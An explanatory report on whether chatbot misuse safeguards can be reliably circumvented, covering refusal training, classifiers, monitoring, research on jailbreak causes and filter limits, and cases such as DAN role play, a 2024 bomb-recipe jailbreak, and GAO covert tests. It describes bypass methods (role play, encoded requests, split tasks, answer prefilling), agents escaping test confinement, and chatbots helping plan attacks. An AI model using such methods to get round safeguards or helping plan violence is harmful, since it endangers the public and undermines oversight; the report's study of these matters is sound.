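# Whether the misuse safeguards of consumer chatbots can be reliably circumvented

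## What protects a chatbot against misuse, and what counts as getting round it?

Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions and write text and computer code. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue whatever a user types. That text covers chemistry, microbiology and computer security, so the models can provide information useful to attackers as well as students. Their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI) therefore build the chatbots to refuse to help with bombs, cybercrime and biological weapons. People have repeatedly found ways round those refusals, and the companies have added defences in response.

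A safeguard, or guardrail, is any measure a developer puts on or around a model to stop it from helping people cause harm. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Whether anyone can do this "reliably" depends on the definition, and journalists, auditors and developers do not all use the same one.

### The layers a request passes through

A chatbot's outermost safeguard is the company's written usage policy. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* forbids using its services to develop, procure or use weapons, including conventional ones, or to break into other people's systems. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also forbids attempts to circumvent safeguards, so even a failed jailbreak can break the rules. Anthropic has a similar policy, and *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a ConductAtlas page that tracks changes to the company's terms, records a revision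 effective 12 November 2026 that adds provisions on weapons development and an explicit option to warn users. A policy does not itself prevent misuse, but it gives the company grounds for closing an account.

The next safeguard is refusal training, which the developer completes before the user types anything. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, describes the usual procedure. Developers collect examples of good behaviour, including refusals to give bomb-making instructions, and train the model to imitate them. People, or another AI system following written principles, then compare alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. When it receives the request for an explosive device, a model trained this way should decline in its own words. Some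 developers also filter dangerous material out of the training text. Much of that material is dual-use (it has both legitimate and harmful uses), and the Forum reports that developers rely more on measures they apply after release.

A safety classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A classifier that reads requests can block one even if the model would have answered it. Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers for the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead.

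A second classifier can check the answer, in some systems while the model is still writing it. This can catch disguised requests that look innocent but lead to answers that don't. Both checks make mistakes. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this range of blocked requests the safety margin. The harmless requests that users find blocked are false positives. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

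If the answer still gets through, the developer can find out afterwards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it can then end the session, pass the exchange to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, inform the police. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, as explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. OpenAI revokes the access of people it detects planning violence, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. Monitoring cannot take back an answer the user has already read, but it can shorten the time in which that user goes on asking.

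The last layer restricts who can use a model at all. Claude Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, an arrangement known as trusted access.

### App, developer access and downloaded model

Which of these layers apply depends on how people access the model. In a consumer app, the provider controls everything between the user and the model. Developers use an API, an interface through which other firms' software sends requests to the model. They write the standing instructions and design the product, but the model still runs on computers the provider controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the model's files.

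| Layer | Consumer app | Developer access | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Yes, backed by account closure | Yes, backed by account closure | Written terms only |
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the user can train it away |
| Classifiers on request and answer | If the provider runs them | If the provider runs them | Only if the person running the model adds them |
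| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | None by the original developer |
| Limits on access | Yes | Yes | None once the files are public |

The safeguards in the last column are weak because whoever runs the model controls them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can rapidly undo refusal training. A firm that builds a product on an open-weight model can add classifiers, including some published by Google and Meta, but these don't stop a person who runs the model at home without them.

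Providers of hosted models choose whether to add the extra layers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Security Leaderboard* that they usually do. They tested flagship models from four companies for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. They sent every request through developer access, so the same companies' consumer apps may behave somewhat better or worse than the results show.

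### Three things that are not jailbreaks

When a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a plain question, its safeguards have failed or never covered the request, but nobody has got round them. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, distinguishes such failures from successful jailbreaks. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety under normal conditions and its safety under jailbreak attempts. A small gap does not necessarily mean strong safeguards, because a model that answers harmful questions freely would also show a small gap. Timm and colleagues dealt with this problem by first putting their requests to the models without any jailbreak. In chemistry and explosives, where their expert reviewers had partly disagreed about how harmful the requests were, every model declined almost all of them.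 A developer may also never have meant to block an answer. Anthropic, for instance, counts questions about historical software vulnerabilities as benign use.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round the developer's rules. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which an outsider targets the user by hiding instructions in a web page, e-mail or file. The model follows those instructions when it reads the text for the user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government testing centre combined prompt injection with ordinary software flaws to attack ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on websites for its user, and succeeded about half the time.

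In the third case, in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools over many steps) reached real computer systems during testing. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) mentions the best known of these incidents, in which OpenAI's models got onto the open internet and carried out intrusions affecting Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents misbehaved and the barriers meant to confine them failed, but no member of the public had talked a chatbot out of a refusal. Those barriers are separate from the safeguards a chatbot user meets.

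### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks little beyond one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cybercrime. Anthropic also uses the term "minor jailbreak" for one that gets past a classifier but unlocks only requests in the safety margin, which were probably harmless anyway.

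Testers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. Timm and colleagues require a technique to succeed on at least 75 per cent of a domain's harmful requests, which is 54 of the 72 in each domain. Anthropic requires it to unblock "a wide range" of harmful behaviours and gives no percentage. Two statements that nobody has found a universal jailbreak may therefore rest on different tests.

The distinction can have serious consequences. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. The company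 called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak in its statement on the order, and later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. This is Anthropic's account, and the company was defending its product. It also said that the government's letter contained no specific details of the concern.

Companies and testers often disagree about whether a jailbreak is real or how serious it is. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many AI companies before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he complains that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest their severity.

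### Four senses of "reliably circumvented"

The claim that people can reliably circumvent a chatbot's safeguards can mean any of the following:

1. Single success: someone gets one forbidden answer once.
2. Breadth: one technique works across a whole domain.
3. Low skill: a person without special skill can do it.
4. Durability: the technique keeps working after the developer has seen it, and before the developer closes the account.

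The industry has begun to make similar distinctions. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a first framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors: the capability a jailbreak unlocks, the scope of that capability, how easily someone can use the technique and how easily others can discover it. Scope corresponds roughly to breadth, and ease of use and discovery to low skill. Durability is not a factor, and Anthropic's own earlier draft of a severity scale includes it only as a possible reason to raise a rating when a developer has no near-term fix. The capability gained is separate from all four senses, since a technique could work every time and still yield only what is available in a library.

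Getting past a chatbot's safeguards once is much easier than finding a technique that works across a whole domain, and headlines can blur the two. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, had investigators pose as attackers on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Safeguards triggered on all four, but the investigators still obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. MeriTalk's title, *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), is therefore accurate. However, the investigators tried only one of two attack scenarios on each platform, and the GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. A test of that design can establish a single success on each platform, but not that one technique works across a whole domain.

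The two can differ widely. If a technique works on 5 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 50 times has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, of getting at least one forbidden answer. Yet the technique falls far short of the 75 per cent needed to count as universal.

Timm and colleagues measured breadth, and their results varied more between models. In June and July 2026 they ran 1,500 combinations of known techniques against each model and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results are compatible with the GAO's, which came from earlier versions and other requests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still have given some harmful answers, because the researchers dropped any technique that worked on fewer than half of a small first sample. They also left out attacks that adapt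 to a model's replies, which they expect to work better against the most robust models.

Low skill here means little expertise in handling language models. Anthropic separates this expertise from expertise in the field of attack, such as hacking, and someone may have plenty of one and none of the other. A published technique lets a beginner copy an expert's work, and according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a simple web search turns up the components of some working jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes. Experience still helped a great deal in the same tests. Of 500 combinations that an experienced tester put together, 231 were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 18 of 1,000 random combinations.

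How long a circumvention keeps working depends on how quickly the developer fixes the gap and notices the user. Within weeks of the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the specific technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Such a fix may block one version of a technique but miss similar ones. Timm and colleagues expect widely shared prompts to become less effective as companies patch them, but they expect the underlying ideas to keep working in new wording. One company suspended an account only after the GAO's investigators had finished testing, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two other companies' platforms removed parts of the chat histories, but the GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

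## Why can a model trained to refuse still be persuaded?

A language model's refusal is a learned tendency, not a fixed rule like a password check, which rejects a wrong password whatever else the visitor types. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the conversation so far. Refusal training makes the opening words of a refusal very likely after a harmful request. But the rest of the user's text also affects the calculation, and some ways of asking make a refusal much less likely. People began testing the limits of this tendency as soon as ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

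### Role play in 2022 and 2023

The earliest safeguards were fairly simple to get past. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, reports that users could ask the chatbot to ignore its rules. Many used role play, which Vice described as giving ChatGPT a character with different rules from those OpenAI had set. The best-known character was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) describes how a college student used it to get an opinion on Hitler, a subject ChatGPT would normally decline to comment on. Getahun says members of a Reddit forum kept revising the character.

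*Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) profiles Alex Albert, a computer science student who opened a website early in 2023 where visitors could post jailbreaks and vote on how well they worked. Much of the jailbreaking was for fun. Albert used jailbreaks to get better imitations of Ernest Hemingway, and Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used one to get a basketball prediction. But Albert had also obtained directions for building weapons.

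OpenAI told Metz that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but that it would warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking its policies. It also gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, stronger restrictions. One role-play jailbreak that worked on the original ChatGPT model worked on GPT-4 only occasionally. By April, however, a user had sent Albert a prompt that used a different role and could get GPT-4 to explain how to make a simple incendiary weapon. Riedl expected "sort of a race", in which some jailbreaks would stop working as the models changed and people would find new ones.

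### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

Why did new variants keep working? Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. These objectives compete when a user writes a prompt that sets safety against the other two. In role play, for example, the user gives detailed instructions for a character, and the model has learned to follow instructions. A refusal would also be an implausible continuation, because characters in the model's training text rarely break off to apologise. Wei and colleagues doubt that more safety training of the same kind can remove the conflict, because the usual method also penalises a model for drifting too far from its original way of writing.

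Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can understand requests in forms that its safety training didn't cover. The model learns its general abilities from a huge and varied body of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller one. For example, it may answer a harmful request written in an unusual encoding as if it were harmless.

To test these ideas, the researchers tried 30 prompting methods, including a control that left the request unchanged, on GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, which is authorised testing for weaknesses, so the companies had already had a chance to train against them. When the requests were unchanged, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in 3 per cent of cases and Claude never did. The most effective method, a combination of several simpler ones, raised the rate to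 94 per cent for GPT-4, and another combination reached 84 per cent for Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model. They then tried their three strongest methods on 317 new requests, and at least one of the three worked for 96 per cent of them on GPT-4 and 99 per cent on Claude.

These figures count answers that addressed the harmful request. The researchers did not grade the answers for accuracy or usefulness, so the results measure refusal and don't show how much an attacker would have gained.

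The effects of small changes to the techniques support the explanation. One technique, which pushed the model towards an agreeable opening, worked on 22 per cent of the requests to GPT-4, but on only 6 per cent with a neutral opening. Another, which discouraged the usual phrases of a refusal, worked on 25 per cent, but never worked when the researchers reversed its instructions.

Mismatched generalisation can make a more capable model easier to misuse. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in one encoding and gave harmful answers to 3 per cent of them. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34 per cent, because it could read the encoding but its safety training did not cover that ability. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data will not solve the problem by themselves. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they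 protect.

They could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes their account as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation from cases where a model resists each technique alone but not the techniques combined.

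### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of a model's answer change with refusal training. They compared versions of two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, with and without safety training. They chose these two because they thought the models' safety training was closest to that of the leading commercial models.

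A short formula shows what they suspected. Let *x* be a harmful request, *h* a harmful answer and *h*₁ the first token of that answer. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁).

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is the probability that it produces the first token, multiplied by the probability that it produces the rest once it has started. If training pushes the first probability to zero, the product is zero and the model looks safe. But the second probability may still be close to one, in which case anything that gets the model past the first token brings out the rest of the answer.

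The researchers tested this with 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to grade the answers, counting only those with the worst possible score as harmful. The safety-trained Llama-2 began 96.1 per cent of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but when the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase and let it continue, the rate fell to as little as 2.1 per cent. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Starting the answer with a refusal therefore made a model without safety training almost as safe as one with it.

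They also measured how much the trained and untrained versions' predictions differed at each token of a harmful answer. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. When they gave the safety-trained models the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50 per cent as the opening grew longer.

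Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write example answers don't begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse halfway through. When a model trains on ratings of its own answers, it soon refuses from the first word, so it almost never produces a half-finished harmful answer that training could penalize.

Users of a consumer app can't normally write the start of the chatbot's answer, but some jailbreaks have the same effect by making an agreeable opening more likely. With enough attempts, an answer may also begin without a refusal by chance, since models usually pick their tokens partly at random. The finding helps explain why a little further training can undo the safeguards of an open-weight model. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the first few tokens changed most.

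The proposed fix adds the missing examples. The researchers trained Llama-2 further on 256 harmful requests, and in half of the cases they put up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts that drew a harmful answer.

| Type of attack on Llama-2 | Before the repair | After the repair |
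|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-generated text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated attempts with altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The repaired model lost little quality in ordinary use. In a standard comparison with an older model, judges preferred its answers 49.5 per cent of the time, against 51.8 per cent before the repair. But nearly one in five attacks with computer-generated text still worked, and further training on harmful examples could still break the model. A separate method, which limits how far later training can change the first few tokens of an answer, cut the success rate of one such attack from 88.9 to 4.6 per cent, but it helps only where the developer controls that training. Qi and colleagues warn that new attacks designed against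 these repairs may defeat both.

Later work suggests that shallow refusals result from the training method and that developers can deepen them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version divided into stages. In three models, staged training suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly over the whole answer, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines the internal state of models as they produce harmful text. The signal that separates harmful from harmless content becomes clearer as the answer goes on, but it is easy to detect only when the researchers insert a marker that normally opens the model's turn. The model's internal state apparently contains the information needed to stop, even when the model keeps writing. These experiments used research models and do not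 establish how deep refusals go in chatbots sold in 2026.

### Long conversations and divided tasks

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation grows. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that they work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade over many messages. The company was writing about users in distress, to whom ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but much later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) suggests that safeguards weaken because safety training contained few multi-turn conversations and red-teamers typically kept to a single topic, an explanation that fits mismatched generalisation.

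Developers can work on this weakness directly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95 per cent reliable even in longer and more difficult conversations. The figure is OpenAI's own and again concerns mental health. A person in crisis is usually not trying to defeat the safeguards, so the figure is weak evidence of how well they work against someone who is trying.

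A harmful task split across several messages is harder to guard against, because the model may handle each message correctly and still help with the task. Suppose a burglar asks how a type of lock works, then how home alarms call for help, and later when people on a typical street are out at work. Locksmiths, homeowners and novelists ask the same questions, so only the combination suggests a burglary, and the burglar can spread the questions over several chats, accounts or even companies. Much knowledge of chemistry, biology and computer security also has both harmless and harmful uses. If a developer blocks every question that could be part of a harmful plan, it also blocks many harmless users.

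OpenAI has tried to give its models more context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default ChatGPT model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52 per cent where a user might harm others and by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm. Within a single long conversation, the improvement for harm to others was only 16 per cent. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so it is unclear how many failures remain. In May 2026 the system covered only these two kinds of danger, and OpenAI said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

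### A theoretical limit on filters

If a model is unreliable, a developer can add a filter that reads each prompt first, letting ordinary prompts through and stopping those that would lead to harmful answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that, for some models, no filter can do this if it runs significantly faster than the model.

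The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of sealing a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The sender multiplies two large secret prime numbers to get *n*, chooses a random number *r* and seals the message with a key derived from

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*. Someone who knows the two primes can calculate this quickly. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, must square a number *t* times in a row, and using more computers does not speed this up. In the proof, an attacker seals a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to open it. The filter does not, and to the filter the prompt is indistinguishable from an ordinary one.

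The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that the filter is weaker than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings while in use. A weaker filter is realistic, since one as large as the model would be expensive, and Anthropic describes its own classifiers as smaller systems. But the proof also needs a model that looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this model is contrived. They argue that weaknesses that at first looked artificial have led to real attacks before, and cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform.

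They prove a similar limit for filters that read answers. It holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model, but it requires harm that is hard to recognise, as in their example of a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Where harm is easy to recognise, they note, a filter on answers is trivial to build. Plain instructions for making a bomb are probably easier to recognise as harmful than security code that could serve either a defender or an attacker.

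Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) has a headline that goes further than the theorems it covers. Ball and colleagues show that some possible models defeat every efficient external filter, so external filtering has no general guarantee. They do not show how often filters fail on an actual chatbot, or how much time and skill an attacker would need. Their results also do not cover filters that can read a model's internal state, or measures such as closing an account. In practice, most attackers have to find a hole, and an imperfect filter can make that harder. The proof does support the earlier argument for safety-capability parity, because in both cases a weak filter can miss content that a stronger model can interpret.

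### Models that reason about the rules first

Another approach is to improve the model's own judgement. In deliberative alignment, a developer teaches a model the text of its safety policy and trains it to reason through the relevant parts before it answers. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists this among its new training methods. In principle it should help with mismatched generalisation, because a model can apply a written rule to kinds of request that its training examples didn't include. It should help less with divided tasks, since the model can't work out an intent that the user never reveals. The model also generates its reasoning with the user's prompt in its context, so a clever prompt may influence the reasoning too.

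It is hard to judge from the companies' reports how much the method helps in practice. OpenAI had been sending the most sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models, which suggests that it trusted them more. In October 2025 it said that it would send many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, to give helpful answers more quickly. Neither decision measures how well the models resist a determined attacker. The FAR.AI tests of 2026 do not show how much the method helps either, because they covered complete systems and cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of the other safeguards.

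### Why a jailbreak is harder to patch than a software bug

Safeguards outside the model don't necessarily share its weaknesses. A classifier has one task, so a prompt that exploits the model's training to be helpful may have no effect on it. If a technique gets past refusal training in half of all attempts and past a classifier in a tenth, and the two fail independently, one attempt in twenty succeeds. Attackers will look for techniques that defeat both, so the true rate could be much higher. Anthropic accepts that users can jailbreak classifiers too, and relies on several imperfect layers to make misuse of Fable 5 difficult and expensive.

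Even so, the company considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It says that ordinary software always has vulnerabilities too, but that those are generally easier to find and patch. A programmer can usually trace a software bug to particular lines of code, rewrite them and check that the attack no longer works. A model's tendency to refuse depends on billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, so there is no faulty line to rewrite. The developer can only train the model or a classifier on examples of the jailbreak and hope that the effect carries over to the endless other possible wordings.

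Claude v1.3 shows that safety training can block harmless requests and still miss harmful ones. Anthropic had apparently trained it against harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, including one that worked on 75 per cent of the requests to GPT-4. It also refused a harmless request written in the same role-play form. But other kinds of jailbreak worked, and at least one succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests. Anthropic faced the same trade-off three years later, in June 2026, when it trained a classifier to stop the technique from the Amazon report. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

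## What does the record show for explosives and attack planning?

Weapon recipes were among the first things people tried to get out of ChatGPT, and testers still ask for them. Chatbots normally refuse a plain request for a bomb recipe, so it is easy to see when a jailbreak has worked. According to an earlier GAO note on malicious uses of generative AI, researchers claimed that they had bypassed a new system's safeguards a day after its release and obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon.

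### A bomb recipe in 2024

In September 2024, TechCrunch reported that a hacker known as Amadon had used role play to get ChatGPT to explain how to make a homemade bomb. After ChatGPT refused a plain request, Amadon proposed a game and, over several messages, set up a fictional world where the chatbot's usual rules did not apply. TechCrunch showed the answers to Darrell Taulbee, a retired University of Kentucky researcher who had worked with the US government on making explosive materials harder to misuse. He judged that many of the steps would produce an explosive mixture.

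Amadon reported the jailbreak to OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find security flaws. OpenAI replied that safety problems in a model do not fit such a programme well, because they are not separate bugs it can fix directly. That is a fair description of the patching problem, but it left open what the company would do about this jailbreak. The case shows one success by someone experienced in jailbreaking, but not how often the method worked or whether a beginner could have used it.

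### What real attackers asked

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and several other people had minor injuries. Las Vegas police said a week later that he had used ChatGPT while preparing, asking about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. The police did not describe any trick to get past a refusal. Many of his questions probably did not trigger a safeguard, because hunters and people buying fireworks ask similar ones.

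Less is publicly known about the Palm Springs bombing. Guy Bartkus died on 17 May 2025 when he set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic there. In June, federal prosecutors charged another man with supplying him with chemicals. Their criminal complaint cites records from an AI chat application in which a user, believed to be Bartkus, asked about making powerful explosions. The prosecutors did not name the application or allege that Bartkus had jailbroken it. Without the full conversation, nobody can say whether the application ever refused, or whether its answers made any difference to the bomb.

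In both cases, a bomber consulted a chatbot, but the authorities have not shown that he circumvented a safeguard. They have not shown this for the shooting at Florida State University either. The suspected gunman allegedly discussed plans for a campus attack with ChatGPT, according to a news report republished by the House Homeland Security Committee. Florida's attorney general has expanded an investigation of OpenAI as a result.

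An attacker in Canada got round a safeguard without a jailbreak, by opening a second ChatGPT account. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, OpenAI had banned the attacker for breaking its usage policy but did not alert the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" in the conversations. The attacker used the second account to keep talking to the chatbot in the period before the attack. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it would strengthen its systems for detecting such evasion. Closing an account limits how long someone can use a jailbreak only if the company can recognise that person when they return.

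### Help without a jailbreak

Some chatbots help with violent plans even when nobody tries to trick them. In November and December 2025, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate and the broadcaster CNN tested ten of them. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten would help: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Character.AI and Replika.

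The other two, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, refused most of the time. AI CERTs, a certification company, puts the total at 720 responses and says Claude refused 68 per cent of requests, usually while discouraging violence. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange. Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, sometimes encouraged violence. In one exchange it suggested physically harming bullies, according to Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*.

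These are baseline failures in MLCommons' sense, and the differences between companies suggest that many were avoidable. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, blames a lack of corporate will rather than technical difficulty. His group campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Claude's results partly support it. Claude refused about two thirds of such requests, so the other chatbots could presumably refuse more than a handful. Even Claude did not refuse about a third of the time. Planning requests are often dual-use, but here the supposed teenager had given the chatbots reason to suspect violence, and most of them helped anyway.

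### The GAO's covert test

The most detailed public evidence on attack planning comes from the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) test in spring 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had asked the office how people could misuse commercial AI tools. GAO published its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), on 18 November 2026. The auditors used survey and web-traffic data to pick the four most-used American platforms. They chose two scenarios: a bombing with a homemade device that would kill or injure many people, and sabotage of the electrical grid to hurt the economy. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

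The companies did not know about the test. The report labels the platforms A to D and withholds the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell which two chatbots gave information about explosives. Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that the office had debated whether to publish the work (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. All of them are older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI began releasing in September 2026.

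Every platform refused at first. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes the auditors as saying that both platforms in the explosives scenario "eventually generated the requested information". One platform in the grid scenario would not explain how to acquire materials, but later did. The auditors got past the refusals with what the GAO calls common techniques. According to Homeland Security News Wire, these included role play, encoded requests, harmful requests disguised as legitimate ones, and a series of small steps that each looked harmless.

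None of these techniques was new. Wei and colleagues had tested role play and encoded requests in 2023, and the small steps exploit the weakness of safeguards against tasks split into parts. The published accounts do not specify which technique worked on which platform, but some methods of this kind still worked against consumer chatbots after three more years of safety training.

### Who judged the plans

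The auditors checked the results through research, surveillance, site visits and interviews with experts. Walsh told Cybernews that they showed the explosives instructions to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the device would detonate. Other experts confirmed that the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The GAO called the plans "largely viable".

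The GAO itself sets out limits to that judgement. It assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether an attack would succeed. IBTimes UK reports that the auditors changed some of their checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. They also found mistakes, including inaccurate maps, a platform's failure to account for physical barriers, and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event.

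The last mistake seems to conflict with Walsh's remark to Cybernews that the two explosives platforms were completely free of hallucinations (invented facts). If the accounts in FedScoop and Homeland Security News Wire are right, only the explosives plans named exact dates, so the wrong date must have come from one of those plans. Walsh may have been thinking only of the instructions for the device. The commander's opinion is strong evidence about those instructions but little evidence about the rest of the plan.

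It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. MeriTalk reports that the auditors assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest. The GAO pointed to its description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That supports a finding of single success, but it does not show that a person without the auditors' experience would have produced the same plan. The GAO accepts that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

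### How the companies replied

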